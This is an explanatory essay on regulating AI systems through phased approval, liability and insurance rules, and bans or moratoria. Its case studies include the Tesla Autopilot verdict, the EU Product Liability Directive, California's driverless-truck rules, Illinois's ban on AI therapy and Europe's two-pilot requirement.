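Regulators can also relax approval requirements as a system proves reliable, as Utah plans to do. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers can count only the errors they notice. If they catch a share *c* of serious errors and find none in *n* cases, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/(*cn*) instead of 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean reviews, that is 0.1% for a perfect reviewer and 0.2% for one who catches half. Reviewers may also grow less attentive after months without finding an error, and then miss more errors, which makes the record look cleaner. Planting known errors among the cases would reveal this decline before the regulator relied on the record.

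Human approval can be phased out for some decisions before others. Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions. A medical regulator could similarly stop requiring approval for routine statin renewals long before it does so for blood thinners. Once approval is no longer required, reviewing a random sample of cases shows whether the error rate is rising, but it prevents few errors, because a reviewer who sees 10% of outputs can catch at most about a tenth of the mistakes. Full review should resume temporarily after a major software update.

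## What do liability rules and compulsory insurance achieve?

Permits and oversight duties depend on an official who decides in advance how a firm may use its system. Liability leaves that decision to the firm but changes what the firm stands to lose. The invented firm discussed earlier launched too early because it paid for only $10 million of the $60 million of harm. If the law makes it pay for all the harm, it loses $30 million by launching, since it collects $80 million and spends $50 million before paying for harm. It may still launch, but it now has a reason to keep testing until the expected harm falls below $30 million.

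Society would gain from a launch once the harm fell below 50, but the firm waits until it falls below 30 because other people receive 20 of the benefit. Full liability can therefore turn a launch that is too early into one that is somewhat too late.

### Negligence and strict liability

The economist Steven Shavell compares the two basic rules with a simple model. In Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, a firm spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* then happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society, *x*\*, is the one that minimizes

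*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Under strict liability, the firm pays *h* after every accident it causes, so it faces this same sum and chooses *x*\*. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below the court's standard. If that standard is *x*\*, the firm meets it exactly, because spending less would expose it to claims and spending more would gain it nothing. In that case, both rules produce the same level of care.

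Negligence can lead a firm to deploy more than strict liability would. Suppose a customer will pay $12 for a delivery robot's trip. The firm must spend $10 on care, and the trip still causes $5 of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it earns $2 and makes the trip, while society loses $3. Under strict liability, the trip costs the firm $15, so it doesn't make the trip. This difference matters more when more harm remains despite the firm's care.

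A court could in theory call it negligent to run too many robots, but judges rarely have the information to say that 800 would have been reasonable and 1,000 was not. Shavell notes that the same problem affects any behavior that is hard to write into a standard of care, including research and development. The choice of launch date often has this problem too. A jury can decide that a company should have tested its brakes in the rain, but it would struggle to decide that a careful company would have waited another two years to launch.

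Negligence also requires the court to know what proper care is. Courts have little settled practice to consult for driverless trucks or prescribing software, and a company that can't predict the standard may spend too much on care to avoid a mistaken verdict. Under strict liability, the court has to determine only what harm occurred and who caused it.

Under strict liability, people who know they will be fully compensated have less reason to be careful, which is why courts usually reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was negligent. Strict liability can also put a new technology at a disadvantage against an old one. Suppose human drivers do 10 cents of harm per mile but pay for only 5, because many of their crashes involve no provable carelessness. A robotaxi company that does 8 cents of harm and pays for all of it has the higher bill, although its cars are safer. If it reduced harm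 by as much as Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, it would pay about 2 cents, less than the human drivers. Strict liability is therefore hardest on systems that are only slightly safer than people, and the advantage of these systems is also the hardest to prove.

### Four things that decide how well liability works

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell named four considerations that determine when lawsuits control a risk better than rules made in advance. He thought two generally favor liability (who knows more about the risk and what the system costs to run) and two favor regulation (whether the injurer can pay and whether anyone will sue).

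A developer usually knows its AI system better than any official does, and liability lets the developer look for the cheapest precaution instead of following a prescribed one. But this only works for dangers the developer has thought of. A regulator that collects incident reports from ten companies may foresee a fault that none of them has noticed. Hospitals may also know more than the developer about how a program behaves on their own patients, and they have little reason to share this if it could be used against them in court.

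Victims are unlikely to sue over a failure they don't notice. A pedestrian hit by a car knows it, but a patient whose sepsis went undetected may never learn that a program was watching for it. Even ordinary medical negligence rarely leads to a claim. Russell Localio and colleagues found in 1991 that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care in New York hospitals filed one. In principle, a court can correct for this by raising damages. If a firm pays for only one in five of the harms it causes, damages of five times the harm restore its incentive to prevent them, but courts seldom know what fraction of the harms a firm pays for.

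Liability is expensive to administer. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time consume a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to examine every application, including those for systems that would never have hurt anyone. A case about AI is likely to cost more than most, since both sides need experts who can read logs and test models. Small injuries then go uncompensated. Nobody sues over a $50,000 injury if the lawsuit costs $200,000, even if the company could have prevented thousands of such injuries cheaply.

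### Proving what caused an error

A claimant normally has to show that the defendant caused the harm. An engineer can often find the broken part in a conventional machine, but a neural network has no faulty line of code to point to. The company may also have retrained it since the accident, and several people may have acted on its output before anyone was hurt.

Better logs would not solve the harder problem of proving which patients an AI system harmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening program misses 12 cancers in a group of women in which radiologists alone would have missed 10. The program has caused two additional misses, but if nobody can identify them, each of the 12 women can show only a one-in-six chance that it caused hers. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 12 would lose and the developer would pay nothing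 for the two misses. If the developer had to compensate all 12 in full, it would owe six times the harm it caused and might withdraw a useful product. Some scholars favor paying each woman a sixth of her loss, but courts apply that idea only in a few kinds of case.

Liability is easier to establish for cars, provided the victim can get the data. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert hired by the victims' side recovered the data from the car's computer.

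In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, and said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a firm can owe large sums even when a careless human was mostly at fault, but it doesn't settle how juries will treat a car with nobody in it, because Autopilot requires a driver to keep watching the road. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, by which time Tesla had changed its software many times. Such a delay makes liability a much weaker deterrent for a start-up that expects to have been sold or closed by then.

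American product liability law is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court.

### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless. It defines software as a product, including AI accessed through the cloud, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. A company that builds a system for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a robotaxi operator that makes its own software can be liable even if it never sells a car. Free and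 open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that puts such software into its product is liable if the software makes the product defective.

For as long as the manufacturer controls the software after the sale, it is liable for defects that an update introduces and for defects that remain because it failed to supply a necessary safety update. If a product learns to behave in unexpected ways, the company that designed it to learn is still liable. The company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer like the one Doctronic first put in its terms of service would fail in Europe. A developer also can't reduce what it owes a patient by pointing to a radiologist who should have caught the error, although the patient's own carelessness may reduce it.

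Under the directive's rules on proof, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that people can understand. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or malfunctioned in an obvious way during normal use. A product that lacks legally required event logs counts as breaking such a rule. If the product is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused any harm of the kind such defects typically cause. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's introduction gives claims about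 AI as an example and adds that the claimant need not explain how the system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

In a case like the Florida one, these rules might have saved the victims much trouble. They would probably not help the 12 women, because a one-in-six chance is not "likely" on any ordinary reading.

The directive also does not impose strict liability in Shavell's sense. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a robotaxi hits someone but a court finds it was as safe as people could reasonably expect, the victim gets nothing under the directive. Judges will therefore have to decide whether the public may expect a car to drive like an average human, a sober one or the best available machine. The directive's only guidance is that the existence of a better product does not by itself make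 another one defective.

Another defense lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. It can therefore protect a company that launches a product before anyone understands the risks. Countries may limit or exclude this defense. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A person injured by a new AI system could therefore have a better chance of compensation in Finland than in Germany.

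### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start one day earlier by correcting the original wording, "after 9 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But if an update or continued learning substantially changes an AI system, it counts as newly marketed at that point, so many existing systems will probably come under the new rules within a few years.

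Member states had to write the directive into national law by the same date, and most were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and southeastern Europe, adds Slovakia to the finished group. In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the old law still applies in countries that are late, although judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to close the gap.

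In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including claims against hospitals or employers that used an AI system badly. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the lawmakers. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

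The debate over a new liability law resumed in the European Parliament in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members asked for one and the center-right's Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and don't call it innovative. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software much like a charger, so it already gives her most of what she wants on that point. But it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, and because it applies to products that are on the market or in service, it is unclear whether it covers harm during development. Stanciuc reports that van Sparrentak wants a law that covers testing as well. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also links the renewed debate to incidents in which AI agents caused trouble before their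 commercial release.

### Firms that cannot pay

None of these rules has much effect on a company that could not pay for the harm it caused. Suppose a firm's AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth its cost to society. But if the firm has only $50 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss without the precaution is at most $500,000 a year, which is less than the precaution costs.

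| Who decides | Most they can lose | Value of cutting the risk by 0.5 points | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| Firm with $50 million and no insurance | $50 million | $0.25 million | No |
| Insurer providing $500 million of cover | $500 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

Compulsory cover of $500 million can therefore change the firm's decision. A fair premium would be $5 million a year without the precaution and $2.5 million with it, so the firm would spend $2 million to save $2.5 million. The premium saving alone pays for the $2 million precaution only if cover is at least $400 million. With cover for only half the loss, the firm would still decline a $4 million precaution that would be good for society.

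This assumes that the insurer can see whether the firm took the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the firm saves $2 million by skipping the precaution. Insurance would then get victims more money after an accident without making the accident less likely. Insurers usually respond by leaving the client to bear part of each loss, but that works poorly here because a firm with $50 million can't bear enough of a $1 billion loss to give it a strong reason to take the precaution.

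Evidence from other industries suggests that the effect of insurance on safety depends heavily on how it is priced. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks in a US state that had used a public fund to pay for cleaning up leaks. When the state closed the fund and owners had to buy private insurance priced according to risk, leaks fell by more than 20%, because owners replaced or shut tanks that were likely to leak. By contrast, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that wider car insurance coverage in American states had led to more traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

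An insurer can inspect a fuel tank and look up how often tanks of that age leak, but no such record exists for a new AI system. The insurer would need 300 firm-years without a catastrophe to be confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that the yearly risk was below 1%, so it could not learn from claims whether a precaution had halved the risk. It would have to rely on audits and engineering judgment, much as a regulator does with a safety case.

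The amounts that laws require are often small. California's vehicle code requires a driverless car company to show that it can pay $5 million, about a fiftieth of what the Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay. Cover of $5 million would make the precaution in the example worth $25,000 to an insurer. The low requirement matters little for a company as well funded as Waymo, but it could matter a great deal for a small one. EU law requires makers of medical devices to have financial cover in proportion to the risk and to the size of the company. Adjusting for size is understandable as help for small firms, but liability deters those firms least. The revised Product Liability Directive forbids countries to cap what a manufacturer owes, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to insure itself. It lets governments set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent firms.

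Shavell lists four remedies besides insurance: minimum asset requirements, safety regulation, criminal penalties, and making another party with some control over the firm share its liability. A parent company is generally not liable for its subsidiary's debts, so shared liability would stop a rich company from putting its riskiest system into a poor subsidiary.

### Britain's insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer compensates the victims. They don't have to prove that the software was defective or that anybody was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This complements the driver's immunity from prosecution under the 2024 Act.

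The arrangement leaves the dispute over causes to two companies that can afford experts. An insurer that handles hundreds of claims about the same model will also notice patterns that no single victim could. A victim who was partly at fault can still receive less compensation. The policy may also exclude the owner's own injuries if the owner tampered with the software or failed to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was safety-critical.

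There is little evidence of how the rule works in practice. It took effect in 2021 but applied only to vehicles on a government list, which was still empty in 2024. Victims still have to show that the self-driving car caused the accident, which may be disputed if, for example, it braked correctly and another driver ran into it. If insurers find it slow or uncertain to recover payouts from manufacturers, car owners will pay for faulty software through their premiums, and manufacturers' incentive to prevent faults will be weaker in practice than in theory.

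### When insurers refuse

Insurance can restrain a firm only if insurers are willing to cover it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use optional wording from Verisk, whose standard forms much of the industry uses, to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point.

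Insurers worry partly about losses that arrive together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model and one bad update causes all the claims at once. The average is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single bill of $1 billion about once a century. The insurer must keep far more money in reserve, and the premium has to cover the cost of holding it.

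The effect of an exclusion on deployment depends on whether the law makes insurance compulsory. If cover is voluntary, a cautious hospital may drop the AI tool, while a start-up with few assets to lose carries on uninsured. If cover is compulsory, the start-up can't launch until it finds a willing insurer. This gives insurers power close to a regulator's, but without a regulator's duty to consider patients who would have benefited. Some insurers do sell AI-specific policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and a Lloyd's-backed product for AI failures appeared in 2025.

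American nuclear law offers one model for covering the largest losses. The operator of each large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. The law caps their liability at that amount. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to worry about careless competitors. But it would need members rich enough to pay, and the cap would leave the public to bear any losses above it.

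### Does liability discourage innovation?

The best-known evidence that liability can do so comes from medical implants. Vitek, whose jaw implants had begun to fail, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued its polymer supplier, DuPont, instead. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of many kinds of implant. In a 1993 letter to customers, which Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont cited the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with them.

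Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants because those had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

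The figure measures what happened when suppliers with little to gain from a market faced lawsuits over products they had not designed, so it doesn't show how liability affects innovation in general. Two earlier studies, one by the same researchers, found that greater liability was associated with more research or patenting on average, perhaps because firms then invest in safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found narrower effects when the device makers themselves were sued. It followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendants were roughly 40% less likely to submit a new device to the FDA in the category concerned. Other categories were unaffected, patenting did not slow, and submissions recovered soon after the cases ended. Devices introduced during and after the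 litigation were safer than earlier ones.

Parts of the AI industry resemble the implant market. A few large developers sell general-purpose models to many small firms, and medical customers may bring in only a small share of their revenue. If a start-up goes bankrupt after its diagnostic tool injures patients, the patients' lawyers will consider suing the company that supplied the model. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. A developer facing that risk might forbid medical use of its models, and the liability rule would then have the effect of a ban even though no legislature had voted for one.

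Copying the 1998 exemption would be risky, however. DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, since it had supplied an ordinary material and Vitek had decided how to use it. A model developer can often correct the error that hurt the patient, while its customer may be unable to. Under the EU's directive, the maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, unless the component maker proves that the defect came from the product's design or the product manufacturer's instructions. A start-up that used a general model for a plainly unsuitable job would then bear the cost itself, while the developer would still be liable for faults in the model.

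## When is a ban or moratorium justified?

Permits, oversight duties and liability rules allow a system to be used on certain terms, while a prohibition bars its use. Prohibitions differ from one another mainly in how they end.

| Type | How it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Lawmakers repeal it | Illinois's 2025 law against therapy by AI |
| Dated moratorium | It lapses on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | A 2023 California bill, later vetoed, that would have blocked permits for autonomous trucks until 2029 |
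| Conditional moratorium | Someone meets a stated condition | The US government's 2014 pause in funding for certain risky virus experiments, which it lifted in 2017 after adopting a policy for reviewing them |
| Refusal to change a rule that requires a human | The regulator amends the rule | Europe's requirement for two pilots in an airliner |

Refusing to change an old rule has much the same effect on a developer as a ban on AI, though it doesn't look like one because the rule usually predates the technology. A moratorium with a fixed end date can expire before anyone has learned anything, while one that ends only when a condition is met can last indefinitely if the condition is out of reach or nobody is working to meet it.

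### The case for prohibition

Staged rollout assumes that early mistakes will be small and that officials can scale back deployment if one occurs. Prohibition makes more sense where either assumption fails.

The case for a ban depends more on whether harm can spread before anyone stops it than on whether the harm is irreversible. Every death is irreversible, so if irreversibility alone justified a ban, no new car could be sold. A bad update to a program that many hospitals share can hurt patients in all of them on the same day, while a truck crash may kill several people but doesn't spread to other trucks.

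Small-scale use may also reveal too little about a system's safety, or do too much harm when it goes wrong. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million airline flights in 2024, or one in every 5.8 million. By the 3/*n* rule, an airline testing a new way of staffing the cockpit would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it was at least as safe. A small trial could not include that many flights, and a single failure could kill hundreds of people.

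The third reason for a ban or moratorium is that dependence on AI can be hard to reverse. An airline that had stopped hiring second pilots could not bring them back in a month, and a screening service that had let its radiologists go could not quickly return to having two of them read each scan.

A hypothetical example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a system would bring $10 million of benefits a year for ten years, but has a one-in-five chance of containing a hidden flaw that would do $30 million of harm a year.

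| Decision | Expected net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw later | 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40 |
| Wait a year for a study that would reveal the flaw | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 90 − 0.2 × 270 = 36 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw after a year if the flaw appears | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (10 − 30) = 76 |

Waiting for the study is much better than deploying if withdrawal is impossible, but slightly worse if withdrawal is easy and a year of use would reveal the flaw. A year's ban without a study is the worst of the four choices.

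### The case against

Some evidence about a system comes only from using it, and a jurisdiction that bans the system can't collect that evidence itself. It can use evidence from places that allow the system, as California now does when it counts truck companies' test miles in other states. But if every state had waited for another to go first, that evidence would not exist.

A ban also sends people to alternatives. If a state forbids driverless trucks, freight companies keep hiring human drivers, whose safety record is well known. Some users of a banned therapy app may see a therapist, but others may confide in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody designed or tested for therapy.

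Bans can also stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. The rule limited speed, not noise, so the maker of a quieter aircraft had no noise standard to meet. No president ordered its repeal until June 2025.

### The precautionary principle

People who favor prohibition often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak form. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or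 the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

The weak form of the precautionary principle, that a regulator need not wait for proof of harm before acting, is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't determine which measure to choose. It is compatible with a ban, a 50,000-mile test or a warning label, and because it calls for cost-effective measures, someone still has to compare their costs.

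The strong form gives clearer answers, but they are hard to accept on the roads. Taken literally, it would stop a robotaxi company from driving until it had proved its cars safe, which the company can't do without driving. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that the strong form forbids every option when all of them carry risk. Human drivers are also a threat to health, since about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Defenders can reply that the burden of proof falls only on new activities, but then they must explain why a death caused by a new system should count for more than one caused by an old one.

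In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version, arguing that it is reasonable to guard against the worst outcome when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, the worst is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they give up by playing safe. Airliners come much closer to meeting these conditions than cars do. Flying with two pilots is already very safe, so passengers lose little if regulators refuse to change it. The strong form seems most defensible where the existing arrangement is safe and well measured, and least defensible where it kills many people.

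### California's heavy trucks

The California DMV kept autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more off public roads from its first testing rules in 2014 until April 2026. The ban included testing, as 404 Media noted in 2023.

In 2023, California's legislature passed AB 316, a bill backed by the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers. Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* reports that it would have required a person on board self-driving trucks and stopped the DMV from considering permits until 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22, 2023, calling it "unnecessary" and saying that existing law already gave the state enough authority to write rules for these trucks.

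The veto left in place a DMV rule that was stricter than the bill's ban because it kept out trucks even with a safety driver. But the DMV could lift its own rule, whereas only the legislature could have changed the bill once it was law.

Legislators tried again in 2024 with AB 2286, which Newsom vetoed, calling it "nearly identical" to the earlier bill (California Governor's Office, *AB 2286 Veto Message*, 2024). It would have required a human safety operator in the vehicle. It also called for a report on the trucks' performance and their effects on public safety and jobs, if the legislature funded it (CARB, *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)*). The DMV's own ban came with no such report.

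When the California DMV lifted the ban, it required trucks to pass through the testing stages described earlier. The DMV explained at the time that trucks must also stop at highway patrol weigh stations and obey the usual state and federal rules for commercial vehicles. By August, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with permits to test heavy trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

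California's old rule banning autonomous trucks did not specify what evidence, such as a mileage total or crash rate, would require the DMV to reconsider. The ban ended when the agency finished writing new rules. If it had covered only trucks with nobody at the wheel, companies could have started logging their supervised test miles in California years earlier.

On August 5, 2026, the union sued the DMV in Alameda Superior Court, arguing that the agency had skipped an economic study that California requires for major regulations. The union called the new rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs and asked the court to stop the DMV from enforcing them (DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). In its own announcement, Teamsters California (2026) presented the suit as a way to protect the public from dangerous trucks.

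Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, conceded that the procedural complaint may have merit, but objected that the union wants the old ban back, not the missing study (R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026)). He described the safety argument as cover for a labor argument, which may be unfair, since a driver can sincerely worry about both. But the two worries need different remedies. A good crash record could resolve the safety worry, but it would also give drivers more reason to fear for their jobs. A legislature that wants to protect jobs should say so and set a condition about jobs, such as a retraining fund.

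### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois banned therapy by AI in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and the state department that licenses professionals can investigate suspected violations (IDFPR, 2025).

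Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and prepare therapy notes, but they need the client's written consent to use it on a recorded or transcribed session. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may not communicate with clients therapeutically, make its own therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states. The ban on detecting emotions or mental states has no exception for therapist review, so a therapist apparently can't use software that flags signs of suicidal distress in a client's voice, even as a second opinion.

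The law exempts religious counseling, peer support (encouragement from people who have had similar problems) and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The self-help exemption gives companies a reason to relabel their products. Selling an "AI therapist" is illegal, but a company whose general chatbot discusses a user's depression can argue that it never offered therapy.

The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the makers of Ash, an AI therapy app, had stopped serving people in Illinois. The company told users there that the law had left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company had reason to object, because the law had lost it customers, but the risk that people will turn to general chatbots instead is real. In a 2025 survey, Ryan McBain and colleagues found that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice.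 Ash's withdrawal shows that the law changed what companies offer, but nobody appears to have measured whether people in Illinois switched to general chatbots after the ban, or whether fewer of them came to harm.

Researchers can collect evidence that could justify lifting the ban. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomized trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults. Depression fell more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. A stronger trial would compare a chatbot with human therapists and with the general chatbots that people already use, and test how each responds to someone in crisis.

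The Illinois law has no expiry date, review date or exit condition, so only the legislature, which passed it unanimously, could change it in response to such results. The law also has no explicit exemption for research, although a closed study may not count as offering therapy "to the public".

### One pilot at the controls in Europe

European rules require two pilots on airliners with more than nine passenger seats and on all turbojet aeroplanes. Aircraft makers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise for 120 to 150 minutes at a time while the other sleeps. EASA wanted evidence that this would be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and hired outside researchers to look for it.

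Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) ran two simulator experiments, surveyed pilots and reviewed earlier studies for their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They identified several jobs that a second pilot does better than existing technology. One is noticing when the other pilot is unwell. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, but the researchers found no instrument that could match a human observer. Another is catching mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot came back.

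Waking the second pilot doesn't solve the problem at once, because thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. The researchers also pointed out that healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

Some of the evidence was more favorable to the proposal. The experiments found no effect of sleepiness on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, although few pilots took part. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the proposal extends an existing practice.

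EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the International Civil Aviation Organization that the risks were "beyond tolerable levels". IFALPA's claim is stronger than EASA's, because failing to prove that two arrangements are equally safe doesn't prove that one is intolerable. Some evidence was missing because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturers is sensible here, since they have the information and stand to gain from the change.

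The two-pilot rule contains no exit condition, but EASA has said the question could be reopened only if data from ordinary two-pilot flights proved the safety benefit of new cockpit technology. Airlines can therefore test a drowsiness detector while a second pilot is still there to notice if it fails. EASA has not set a required level of performance. The closest thing to one is Rutten and colleagues' recommendation that a detection system should perform about as well as a fellow pilot.

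The timetable has become less certain. In January 2025, EASA moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). After the research ended, the agency planned to concentrate on advanced cockpits for two pilots, but its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking task for those "smart cockpits" as on hold. The delay probably costs the public little for now, because Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' hours, and they found no sign of plans to do so.

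### What a well-designed moratorium contains

A moratorium should cover the dangerous use but allow the work that could show when that use is safe. California's truck ban was too broad because it stopped supervised tests as well as driverless ones. Illinois defined its ban largely by whether someone offers "therapy", so the wording of an advertisement can matter as much as what the software does. A definition based on function would cover any system that holds extended conversations about users' mental health, whatever its maker calls it. That would catch more of the likely substitutes for banned products, but it would also burden general chatbots that many people find helpful. Lawmakers might prefer to set safety requirements for those chatbots instead of banning them.

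A moratorium also needs an exit condition that companies can meet. Suppose California had promised to admit driverless trucks once supervised tests showed that they were no deadlier than trucks with human drivers. Large trucks in the United States are involved in roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, companies would need to drive about 175 million miles without a fatal crash. That would take 100 trucks nearly ten years at 500 miles a day each, so the condition would in practice be a ban.

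Police-reported crashes of all kinds are far more common, at around 1.5 per million truck miles, so 2 million miles without one would be enough to show that the trucks crash no more often than human-driven ones. The same fleet could drive that far in 40 days. A sensible condition might combine a crash rate with tests of rare dangers, such as a burst tire or a closed lane, and a safety case that explains why the results should hold without a driver. The regulator would also have to count the times when the safety driver prevented a crash, because otherwise the record would partly reflect the driver's skill.

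Someone must have both the duty and the money to gather the evidence. AB 2286 made its report depend on later funding, so the legislature could have kept the ban and never paid for the report. Companies that want a moratorium lifted can reasonably bear much of the cost of testing, but an independent body should choose some of the tests and publish the results, including the failures. Where the companies are small or the product is cheap, as with therapy apps, the state may have to pay for the trial. The state should also track what people use instead of the banned product, starting before the ban takes effect to provide a baseline.

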